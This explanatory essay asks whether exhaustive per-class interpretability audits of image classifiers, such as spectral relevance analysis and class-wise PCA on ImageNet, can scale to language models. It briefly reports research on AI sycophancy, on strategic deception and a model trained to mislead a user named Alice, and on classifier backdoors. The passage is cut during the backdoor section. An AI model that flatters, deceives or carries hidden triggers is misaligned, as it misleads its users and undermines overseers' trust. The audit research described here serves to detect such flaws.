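# Can exhaustive per-class interpretability audits scale to open-ended language models?

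## Exhaustive audits by class, and why a language model has no classes to audit by

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One method, the per-class audit, applies to classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. For each class, the auditor lists how the model arrives at it. The audit is exhaustive if it covers every class. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write open-ended text instead of choosing a category, so anyone who wants a comparably complete account of one must first decide what to list in place of classes.

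An audit can reveal flaws that accuracy scores miss. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs and 20 object classes. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 80.45% for an older design (a Fisher vector classifier) and 81.60% for a deep neural network. The neural network responded to the horse and its rider, while the older classifier responded mainly to the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a small copyright tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture made the older classifier stop recognising the horse, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

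### Logits, attributions and spurious features

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes at a layer for a given picture are its activations there. From the last set of activations it computes one score for each class, the logit; in the simplest design the class with the highest logit is the output. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the logit of class $k$ for a picture $x$ as

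$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j + b_k$$

Here $\phi(x)_j$ is the $j$-th of $D$ activations, $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. Because the logit is a sum, an auditor can examine each activation's contribution separately.

An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input, or each internal unit, contributed to one output. The method that exposed the source tag passes the output score back through the layers until every pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$, and the shares add up to the output: $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. For many horse pictures, the method assigned much of the older classifier's positive score to the tag.

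A strategy is a recurring way a model reaches an output. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the attribution maps of the horse pictures by similarity, a technique they named spectral relevance analysis, and found four strategies for the label "horse". The classifier relied on a horse and rider, hurdles and other signs of horse riding, a tag in a portrait-format picture, or a tag in a landscape-format one.

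The tag is a spurious feature in the sense defined by Neuhaus and colleagues. A feature correlates with class $k$ if it appears often in pictures that contain an object of that class, but also appears in pictures that don't. It becomes spurious when the classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and harmful when it is enough to produce the label even with no such object in the picture. For example, classifiers label a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in it. The definition assumes there is a fact about which pictures contain a hummingbird, and that kind of assumption is a problem for language models.

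### Three conditions for finishing

An auditor can finish a per-class audit only under three conditions:

- The possible outputs form a finite list, which the auditor has before starting.
- Each entry comes with a pool of examples.
- There is a definite point at which the auditor has looked at every entry.

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, meets all of them. For every class, Neuhaus and colleagues showed a human labeller ten components (directions along which the activations vary across that class's training pictures), each with five training pictures and a synthetic image that increases the component. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours in total. An earlier study, *Salient ImageNet* (2021), also audited by class but covered only 232 of the 1,000 classes, so it was not exhaustive. It showed crowd workers five features per class and found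 at least one spurious feature in 93 classes.

An "exhaustive" audit covers every class, but it may not find every strategy the model uses. The layer that Neuhaus and colleagues studied has 2,048 units, so each class has 2,048 components, and they call inspecting them all infeasible and unnecessary. The labeller saw ten per class, which is less than half a per cent. On PASCAL VOC, people had looked through attribution maps for all 20 classes and still missed that the neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this only when they grouped the maps automatically.

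### At a single step, a language model is a classifier

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it predicts them one at a time. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, describe each prediction as a classification problem, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the label. The body of the network turns the text so far into a vector of activations $e_t$. A final matrix $W$ turns that vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

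$$p(x_t = j \mid x_{1:t-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(We_t)_j$$

The row of $W$ for token $j$ does the same job as the weights $w_{kj}$ for the class "horse". The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that the training objective is also close to the one for image classifiers.

So at a single step there is a finite list. The Pythia models, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced for research in *Pythia*, have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, according to Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Spectroscopy*. Newer vocabularies are several times larger. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 201,088 entries for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) counts 248,320 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Vocabularies don't grow much with model size, though.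 The watermarking paper lists 50,272 entries for every OPT model, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. At the ImageNet pace of 45 seconds an entry, one person could go through the Pythia vocabulary in about 630 hours, or four months of full-time work.

But nobody uses a language model for one token. The model adds its chosen token to the text and predicts again, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step. With $K$ tokens to choose from and $L$ steps, there are $K^L$ possible sequences. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this out for a round vocabulary of 50,000 and a 20-token continuation and get about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$. For a Pythia model and a reply of 100 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, the sum goes as follows:

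$$\log_{10} 50{,}304 \approx 4.7016$$

$$100 \times 4.7016 = 470.16$$

$$50{,}304^{100} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{470}$$

The audit becomes infeasible long before that. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, and at 45 seconds a pair the labeller would need about 3,600 years.

Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish no model would ever produce, but the plausible ones are still too many to list. If only ten tokens were plausible at each step, there would be $10^{100}$ replies; with two, about $10^{30}$. Many sequences also amount to the same reply. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) argues that the number of ways to word a single meaning grows exponentially with length, so counting strings vastly overcounts the things a model can do. The figure of $10^{470}$ therefore rules out going through the outputs one by one, but leaves open whether a much shorter list exists. To make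 one, somebody has to decide which replies count as the same. For ImageNet, the people who named the classes had settled that before any audit began.

### Why auditing token by token does not restore the procedure

A language model's vocabulary is finite, but an audit that treated each token as a class would lump together predictions that the model makes differently and separate ones that it makes alike. Gordon and colleagues grouped 780,000 predictions from text by how the internal components of Pythia-14M, a very small model, respond to them. The asterisk fell into one group as a multiplication sign and another as a formatting mark. An opening bracket fell into one group before the argument of a function and another before the options of a multiple-choice question. Slashes in fractions, dates and web addresses also fell into separate groups. Yet "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared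 a group when they followed a subject, and so did the letters h, u, y, o and w when they stood for variables after a multiplication sign.

An audit can still work when one label covers several strategies, as it did for the horse class, which had four. The auditor could sort them because a picture either contains a horse or doesn't, so a strategy that relies on the tag is wrong however often it succeeds. A token auditor has no such standard, because no fact determines which texts should be followed by an opening bracket. The auditor has only the text that people happened to write, which often allows several continuations. Zucchet and colleagues note that "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable after "the cat sat on the". Without a correct set of cases for each token, "spurious" has no clear meaning at this level.

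The behaviours that people want audits to catch also span more than one token, and often more than one reply. One example is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *FIGS*, a sycophancy benchmark (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), gives the case of a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model says that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead merely insists and the model then calls the delay deliberate, the model is being sycophantic. If the team lead instead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model is right to call the delay deliberate and wrong to refuse. The model's sentence is the same in both cases, so inspecting that sentence alone can't distinguish them.

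The benchmark's results fit this. Across eight models and conversations of five replies each, only 6% of the sycophancy failures cited by the automated judge were in the first reply, and only 1% of the most severe ones. These shares probably overstate how late sycophancy starts, because the judge quotes the clearest instance rather than the earliest and the simulated users press harder as they go. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, found a smaller gap in the same direction, with sycophancy in 6.99% of responses in multi-turn conversations and 2.53% in single exchanges. One of its models, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both. Audits of single replies can therefore catch some sycophancy but are likely to miss most of it.

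Even the full conversation may not be enough to identify deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) study strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They argue that identifying it requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and about what it would have done in other scenarios. For example, other researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Its answers mislead Alice, but a trained reflex is a likelier explanation than an attempt to make her believe anything. The audit method *ASSERT* (2026) leaves out intent, on the grounds that a transcript cannot reveal it. It counts a statement as deceptive if the statement conflicts with the facts and documents supplied for the scenario, or claims more than they support. This test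 is far easier to apply, but it doesn't separate attempts to deceive from trained reflexes, the distinction Smith and colleagues care about most, and it still needs material from outside the model's reply.

### Parts, behaviours and situations

If outputs can't serve as the list, an auditor can instead try to list the model's internal parts, the kinds of behaviour it shows, or the situations it may encounter. These three are easy to confuse, but an auditor who has gone through all of one still knows little about how much of the others they have covered.

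The benchmark of Pulipaka and colleagues classifies behaviours and situations separately. Its sycophancy half combines seven rules that a model can break (for instance, by giving way to pressure or praising out of proportion) with six areas of life and three levels of severity, giving 126 combinations with at least three scenarios each. Models failed in 57% of scenarios about family and friends but 30% of those about science and technology. Failure rates barely varied with severity, averaging 46.5%, 46.7% and 48.6% from low to high. A list of situations can therefore separate cases in which models behave much the same, and presumably also group together cases in which they behave differently.

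Filling every cell of the grid also doesn't complete the audit the way reaching the last ImageNet class did. A classifier in ordinary use returns the same label each time it sees the same picture, but a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, and the simulated user then reacts to what it wrote. When the researchers ran 100 of the sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three models, only 49% to 62% of the scenarios got the same verdict all three times. The overall failure rates barely changed between runs, so the grid is sound for estimating rates but much weaker as a checklist. The seven rules may also not be all the rules, and an auditor who adds kinds as they turn up can at best estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next sample belongs to a kind not yet seen.

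A model's internal parts look more promising to audit, because there is a finite number of them. However many replies a model can produce, it computes them all with one fixed set of weights, which numbered between 70 million and 12 billion in the models that Biderman and colleagues first released. But that list is long, and a single weight has no meaning that a person could write down, so researchers look for larger units. Some train sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a long learned list. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits the weights themselves into simple subcomponents, chosen so that only a small fraction of them is needed to account for the model's behaviour on any one input. The paper presents the result as a basis for further analysis and says that more work remains. With either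 kind of unit, the parts have no labels or examples attached, so an auditor has to learn what each one does by observing it on some collection of text. A part that matters only in situations missing from that collection will appear to do nothing.

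## How per-class audits of image classifiers work

Once an auditor has the pictures of one class, the main task is to sort them by how the model recognises them. Researchers published three methods for this between 2019 and 2023. Spectral relevance analysis compares attribution maps, class-wise neural PCA identifies how a class's activations vary, and concept extraction rebuilds those activations from a few recurring parts.

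### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues begin by computing an attribution map for every picture of the class. Their technique for passing the output score back to the pixels, layer-wise relevance propagation, works one layer at a time. Suppose unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and unit $j$ already has a relevance of $R_j$. Unit $i$ then gets

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

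Each unit's relevance is divided among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. The shares that reach the pixels form a heat map of the picture. The researchers shrink each map to a 20-by-20 grid to make the maps quicker to compare. Grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells a side gave much the same results.

The next step is a graph in which each map is a point. Two maps get a link, $w_{ij} = 1$, if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, and otherwise $w_{ij} = 0$. The number of neighbours is small, roughly the logarithm of the number of pictures. If $W$ is the table of links and $D$ is a diagonal table of how many links each map has, then the matrix

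$$L = D - W$$

has a useful property. Its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarise the matrix, include one zero for every separate piece of the graph. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero.

Real groups usually have a few stray links between them, so their eigenvalues are close to zero rather than exactly zero. The auditor sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and looks for a sudden jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of groups. (The researchers rescale $L$ so that they can compare classes with different numbers of pictures.) A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each picture to a group, and a person looks at each group to work out what its heat maps have in common.

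The gap between eigenvalues can disappear when groups overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data drawn from four groups. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue is obvious when the groups overlap a little, still visible when they overlap more, and no longer clear when they overlap a lot. Strategies that blend into one another are therefore likely to look like a single strategy.

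For the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, the older classifier's maps showed clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The clusters were the four strategies described earlier. Two of these rely on the tag, one in portrait-format pictures and the other in landscape-format pictures, and a person would probably count them as one strategy. The method presumably separated them because it compares maps cell by cell, and the tag's position depends on the picture's shape.

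The researchers also ran the same clustering on the horse pictures themselves and on the deep neural network's attribution maps. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The tagged pictures stood out only in how the older classifier used them, which is why the method clusters attribution maps instead of pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 classes by the second-smallest eigenvalue, which is low when a class almost splits in two. For the older classifier, "horse" ranked first and "boat" second. This classifier recognised boats by the water around and below them, and the boats themselves counted as evidence against the label. When the researchers tested it on an image of a shipwreck on dry land, it classified the image as "aeroplane".

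The deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by padding that the researchers had added. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels, which around an aeroplane are mostly plain blue sky. One cluster of heat maps had its highest scores along the top and bottom edges. A cluster only suggests a strategy, and showing that the model depends on it requires changing the picture, so the researchers filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most. In pictures without an aeroplane, strips of a uniform sky-like colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves.

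### Ranking a thousand classes

One person can read 20 eigenvalue plots, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training pictures each. In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) replaced the plots with a single score per class, so that an auditor could start with the most suspicious classes. They used the image classifier VGG-16 and linked each attribution map to its ten nearest neighbours.

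The score measures how cleanly the clusters of a class separate. For a given clustering, let $S^{(b)}$ describe how far the cluster centres lie from the overall centre, and $S^{(w)}$ how far the pictures lie from the centre of their own cluster. The researchers look for the direction $v$ along which the first is largest relative to the second:

$$\max_v \frac{v^\top S^{(b)} v}{v^\top S^{(w)} v}$$

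Nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, so they compute this for every number from 2 to 30 and call the average $\tau$.

"Laptop" had by far the highest score, at 4.77. Its pictures include a set of computer-rendered laptops in exactly the same pose. The other classes fell in a fairly narrow band, from 1.28 for "stethoscope" and 1.14 for "book jacket" down to 0.42 for "bannister" and 0.41 for "sliding door".

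Inspecting the clusters revealed various accidental features that came from how people had made or collected the pictures. Many "garbage truck" pictures have the same watermark in the bottom left corner. Some "jigsaw puzzle" pictures are ordinary photographs with a digital puzzle pattern pasted on top. One group of pictures of a stole, a kind of shawl, has digitally rounded corners, and another shows the same wooden mannequin head. Some "mountain bike" pictures have a grey border.

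Anders and colleagues tested several of these artefacts by adding them to pictures of other classes and by removing them from pictures that had them, using software to fill in the gaps. The table shows the average change in the probability that the classifier assigned to each artefact's class.

| Artefact | Added to other classes | Removed from its own class |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle, pattern 1 | +0.016 | −0.015 |
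| Jigsaw puzzle, pattern 2 | +0.842 | −0.916 |
| Jigsaw puzzle, pattern 3 | +0.954 | −0.931 |
| Stole, mannequin head | +0.008 | −0.371 |
| Stole, rounded corners | +0.0004 | −0.176 |
| Mountain bike, grey border | +0.0001 | +0.021 |

Two of the puzzle patterns are enough to make the classifier apply the puzzle label to almost any picture, and it rarely applies the label without them. The mannequin head makes the label "stole" more likely when the picture contains a stole, but has little effect alone. Adding or removing the border also has little effect, although the heat maps highlighted it; the researchers point out that other classes have similar borders. Most of the addition tests used 2,000 pictures, but the mannequin head test used only ten, and the removal tests used between 10 and 44, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

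They also tried a repair for the garbage truck class. They pasted the watermark onto the training pictures of five classes, so that it no longer helped identify the class, and then trained the classifier further. Accuracy on ordinary validation pictures was 99.8%, against 98.2% for a copy trained on the unaltered pictures. When every validation picture carried the watermark, the repaired classifier stayed at 99.8% and the other fell to 96.4%.

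The ranking is useful for deciding where to look first, but a low score is not a good reason to skip a class. In a later version of the work, Anders and colleagues checked by hand the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 picked at random. Among the top 20, a high score was a good sign that the class contained a suspicious strategy. In the other two groups the score was little better than guessing, and some of the lowest-scoring classes had suspicious strategies too. The score can also mislead because the most separate clusters are not always the suspicious ones. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most separate clusters were valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the suspicious cluster, of men's bare upper bodies, came third. The suspicious cluster separated best when the researchers computed attributions at a layer inside the network instead of at the pixels.

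### Class-wise neural PCA

Comparing heat maps cell by cell works well for watermarks and borders, which stay in one place, but less well for bird feeders, which can appear anywhere in the picture. Anders and colleagues tried a distance measure that ignores position and rotation, but found the resulting clusters much harder to interpret. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid the problem by using the activations in the last layer before the output, which summarise the picture.

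They first weight each activation by its importance for class $k$:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In their network $\psi_k(x)$ is a list of 2,048 numbers, one for each unit in the layer, and apart from the constant $b_k$ these numbers add up to the logit. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to the training pictures of one class, it gives directions $v_1, \dots, v_D$, the components. If $\bar\psi_k$ is the average of $\psi_k(x)$ over the class, then a picture lies this far from the average along component $l$:

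$$d_l(x) = v_l \cdot \big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. Multiplying $d_l(x)$ by $s_l$, the sum of the entries of $v_l$, converts the distance into logit units. The result, $s_l\,d_l(x)$, is the component's contribution to the logit, written $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$. The logit is the sum of all the contributions plus a part $c_k$ that is the same for every picture:

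$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_{l=1}^{D} s_l\, d_l(x)$$

The fixed part $c_k$ is the constant $b_k$ plus the sum of the entries of $\bar\psi_k$.

For the class "hummingbird", the second component is the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training pictures. This component contributed between −1.0 and 2.2 in five training pictures picked at random. It contributed 5.7 in one picture of a feeder with no bird, and the classifier was 94% confident that the picture showed a hummingbird.

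To choose the ten components for the labeller, the researchers first keep the 128 with the most variation and generate a synthetic image for each. An optimisation procedure starts from a plain grey image and changes it within a fixed budget to maximise $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. The researchers then keep the ten components whose images the classifier assigns to the class with the most confidence. The procedure raises only one component, so if the image looks like a feeder and the classifier still calls it a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification.

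This only works with an adversarially robust classifier, meaning one trained to withstand small changes to an image that are designed to fool it. With an ordinary classifier, the procedure produces meaningless noise. That might have limited the findings to an unusual kind of model, which is one reason the researchers later tested other classifiers.

A machine-learning researcher then went through all 1,000 classes at 45 seconds a class. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the synthetic image showed mainly something that isn't part of the class, the five training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps fell mostly outside the class object. The researcher marked 337 of about 10,000 components. A second person reviewed those 337 and rejected 15, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes. The second person saw only the marked components, so the review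 could not find spurious features that the researcher had missed. An earlier audit of the same classes had produced a different list of spurious features.

### Testing with pictures that lack the object

The list of 322 features still rested on human judgement, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the class. They ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the relevant component's contribution $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and inspected those at the top. At first they kept a picture only if the class object was absent and four classifiers, three of them ordinary, all mislabelled the picture.

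For the four classes the researchers examined most closely, this strict rule still left between 77 pictures ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car"). The classifiers labelled walls with graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". They also labelled hummingbird feeders "hummingbird", including in some pictures that showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers found more on Flickr, a photo-sharing site.

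They then built a larger test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features. A picture qualified only if two people agreed that it showed the feature but not the class, and at least two of the four classifiers gave it the wrong label. A classifier's score is the chance that it assigns the class a higher probability for a random picture of the class than for a random picture with only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignored the feature would score 1.

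The audited classifier scored 0.630 on average. Other classifiers trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes scored up to 0.882 in the paper's main comparison, and models first trained on a larger set of about 21,000 classes scored up to 0.921 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Some of the troublesome objects, such as bird feeders, are classes in the larger set. This pattern supports the researchers' view that the fault lies mainly in the training pictures. But they chose test pictures that had already fooled some classifiers, so the scores don't measure how often an ordinary photograph of a feeder would fool one.

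Since the logit is a sum, the researchers could also remove a spurious component's contribution whenever it was positive. This raised the audited classifier's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary ImageNet accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost accuracy came from pictures the classifier had been getting right for the wrong reason. In the class "puck", for instance, the cropped test picture often doesn't show the puck.

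### Concept extraction

PCA is one of several ways to break activations into parts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues, in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several earlier methods all solve versions of one problem. Take $n$ pictures of a class and write their activations as a table $A$, with a row for each picture and a column for each of the $p$ units. The aim is to approximate it as

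$$A \approx UV^\top$$

Here $V$ contains $k$ concepts, each a direction in the activations, and $U$ contains the amount of each concept in each picture. The methods put different constraints on $U$ and $V$. K-means clustering assigns each picture exactly one concept. PCA requires the concepts to be at right angles to one another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers, so concepts can be added but not subtracted. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers later applied to language models, fit the same formula.

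Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means on ten ImageNet classes. For ResNet50, a common image classifier, PCA rebuilt the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But PCA's concepts changed the most when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the pictures, with an instability score of 0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. They chose NMF as the best compromise.

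They also point out that PCA can miss a concept present in every picture of a class, because such a concept adds no variation. This matters less for Neuhaus and colleagues, who were looking for features that appear in only some of the pictures. But a spurious feature that appeared in nearly every picture of a class would be hard to find with their method.

A concept can be useful for describing the activations without affecting the answer. Grass, for example, may help to describe how a network represents a photograph of a St Bernard, even if the network doesn't need it to identify the dog. So the next step is to score each concept's importance. In the last layer this is simple, because the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. If $w$ holds the weights for the class, $v_i$ is concept $i$ and $u_i$ is how much of it the picture contains, then the concept contributes

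$$\varphi_i(u) = u_i\, v_i^\top w$$

Fel and colleagues prove that ranking concepts this way is optimal under a test that removes concepts in order of importance and measures how fast the class score falls. Several well-known attribution methods give the same ranking in the last layer. In earlier layers the sum no longer holds, and Fel and colleagues generally measured worse results there.

### Prevalence, reliability and the lemon

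These scores apply to single pictures, so the researchers can identify the most important concept in each one. They use this to define two properties of a concept. Its prevalence reflects how often it is the most important concept in a picture. Its reliability is the classifier's accuracy on the pictures where it is the most important.

The class "lemon" has four main concepts: the texture of the peel, the shape of a wedge, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. The peel texture is the most important in 90% of the pictures. When the pile of round, yellow objects is the most important, the classifier is right only 40% of the time.

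Fel and colleagues show the whole class at once in a strategic cluster graph, where each picture is a dot coloured by its most important concept. UMAP, a technique that reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions, places pictures with similar importance scores close together. Neighbouring pictures are therefore ones that the classifier recognised in a similar way, even if they don't look alike. The scores also help explain mistakes. For example, the classifier called an orange a lemon because of the texture of its peel, and a cathedral roof a lemon because of its wedge shape.

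An unreliable feature isn't necessarily spurious. A pile of round, yellow objects may well be lemons, so shape and colour are relevant even if they sometimes mislead the classifier. A spurious feature can also be highly reliable, as long as the test pictures contain the same coincidental patterns as the training pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues found, for example, that the older classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horse pictures with the copyright tag than of those without it. Reliability shows where a classifier makes mistakes on the available pictures, but not which of its correct classifications would fail on other pictures.

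Fel and colleagues published the results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a website, the LENS Project. Each class has a page with up to ten concepts that ResNet50 uses for it. A visitor sees a synthetic image for each concept and can open crops of real pictures that activate it. Each concept also has an importance percentage, which is its share of the total logits over all the pictures that the model assigned to the class. The concepts for "espresso" include black coffee, foam, latte art and the cup's handle, which the site describes as a bias. The percentage doesn't show whether a concept is legitimate or spurious, so someone still has to read the pages and decide.

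### Class first, strategy second

All three methods sort the pictures by class before looking for strategies. Neuhaus and colleagues, like Anders and colleagues, use the training pictures labeled with that class. The method on the LENS Project's *LENS Method* page instead uses the pictures that the model assigned to the class, correctly or not, so the lemon group can include a misclassified picture of a cathedral roof. In either case, the auditor knows which output to explain before the analysis begins, and every attribution, component or concept score refers to that output.

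The audit separates pictures by class before grouping their activations because class is usually the strongest pattern in the data. Fel and colleagues note that networks tend to bring pictures of the same class together in the last layer. Grouping the activations of all the pictures at once would probably return something close to the list of classes and miss smaller differences, such as the feeder and the copyright tag, that become visible within a single class.

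The second sort has no equivalent of the class list. Lapuschkin and colleagues infer the number of strategies from a gap that may not exist. Anders and colleagues average over 29 possible numbers of clusters. Neuhaus and colleagues stop at ten items per class, as does the Lens site.

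## What the ImageNet audits missed

Two research groups have looked for spurious features in all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their lists differ considerably. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended *Salient ImageNet* from 232 classes to all 1,000 and reported 630 spurious features in 357 of them. Neuhaus and colleagues later reported 322 in 230 classes.

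Each audit flagged classes that the other did not. The earlier audit had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, the test set of Neuhaus and colleagues, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". The earlier audit flagged 357 classes and the later one 230, so at least 127 were flagged only by the earlier audit. The earlier audit flagged 54 of the 100 classes in the test set, and picking 357 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random would have caught about 36. The two audits agree more often than chance, but not by a wide margin. Even where both flagged a class, they may have flagged different features.

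### How the earlier audit worked

Singla and colleagues used an adversarially robust classifier with 2,048 units in its last layer before the output. They scored each unit $j$ for each class $k$ by

$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j^{(k)}$$

where $\bar\phi_j^{(k)}$ is the unit's average activation over the training pictures that the classifier assigned to the class, and $w_{kj}$ is the unit's weight for the class. The score is the amount that the unit adds to the logit on average. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring units per class.

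Five crowd workers then judged each unit. They saw a description of the class and the five pictures that activated the unit most, along with heat maps and copies of the pictures altered to activate it more strongly. Each worker decided whether the unit was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three of the five chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious. In 15 classes, all five units counted as spurious.

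Five pictures is a small sample, so the researchers also asked workers to compare heat maps from 15 of the 260 pictures in the class that most strongly activated the unit. Most workers saw the same thing throughout for 96.5% of the features that belonged to the object, but for only 86.8% of the spurious features.

| | Singla and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items shown per class | 5 single units | 10 components, each combining many units |
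| Basis for choosing them | Largest average contribution to the logit | Most variation, then the classifier's confidence in a synthetic image |
| Who decided | Majority of five crowd workers | One researcher, with a second confirming |
| What they looked for | Any spurious feature | Features that produce the label on their own |
| Spurious features found | 630 in 357 classes | 322 in 230 classes |

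Neuhaus and colleagues warn that their audit is hard to compare with the earlier one because they used stricter criteria and a different classifier, and looked at twice as many items per class. They acknowledge that their test set could favour features that only they had found, so 46% is not an estimate of how often the earlier audit missed something.

The researchers applied their own method to the earlier audit's classifier and took only the top five components. For "hummingbird", these components covered varied pictures, while the earlier audit's five units responded to similar ones and none picked out the bird feeder. The researchers also tested the classifier on Spurious ImageNet and found that it relied on the spurious features for "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". For at least these three classes, the earlier audit had missed features that its classifier used.

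### Short lists and duplicates

Ranking units by average contribution favors common features over rare ones. If a unit added 5 to the logit in the roughly 15% of hummingbird pictures that show a feeder, and nothing in the others, its average contribution would be about 0.75, so it would rank below a unit that added 1 in every picture. PCA ranks components by variance, so it is more likely to pick up a feature that is strong in a few pictures.

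Duplicate units also take up places on a short list. For "badger", three of the earlier audit's five units had exactly the same five top pictures. For "groom", four of the five units had nearly the same pictures, yet the crowd workers classified three as spurious and one as part of the object. They made three of those four decisions by three votes to two. The five PCA components for "groom" included separate ones for the bride, the ceiling lights, and trees and bushes.

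The later audit was also incomplete, because the labeller saw only ten of the 2,048 components per class. The audit chose them by the classifier's confidence in their synthetic images, a method that favours features that can produce the label alone. It would probably have left out a feature that only strengthens the label when the object is also present, such as the mannequin head for "stole".

Both audits also work only if a person can see the feature in a picture or heat map. *Salient ImageNet* warns that its method may not work for signals with no particular location, such as a person's gender or race. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) adds that attribution methods can miss a classifier's sensitivity to size, position or colour profile. These methods also can't highlight something that isn't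 there. If a classifier told bowls from cups by the missing handle, the heat map would have no handle to mark.

### Different methods, different lists

The concepts an auditor finds also depend on the extraction method and on which pictures of the class it processes. Fel and colleagues computed their instability scores by running each method on different subsets of 1,000 pictures, matching the concepts from different runs as closely as possible, and comparing the directions of each pair in the network's activations. A lower score means the concepts changed less.

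| Network | PCA | NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

PCA was the least stable method on all three networks. Neuhaus and colleagues also used PCA, but on weighted activations, so these stability scores may not apply to their components. K-means was the most stable method, but it is incomplete because it assigns each picture only one concept, even when the classifier uses two. An auditor who wants a complete list would probably do better to combine several methods and runs than to choose the most stable method. Feature dictionaries for language models have a similar problem with repeatability.

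### Backdoors

An audit can also miss a strategy because none of the auditor's pictures trigger it. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, distinguish natural artefacts from backdoors. A natural artefact, such as the watermark on the garbage truck pictures, gets into a dataset by accident. It usually appears alongside the real object, in only one or a few classes. The classifier can therefore learn from both the object and the artefact, and the artefact tends to influence it less than a backdoor does.

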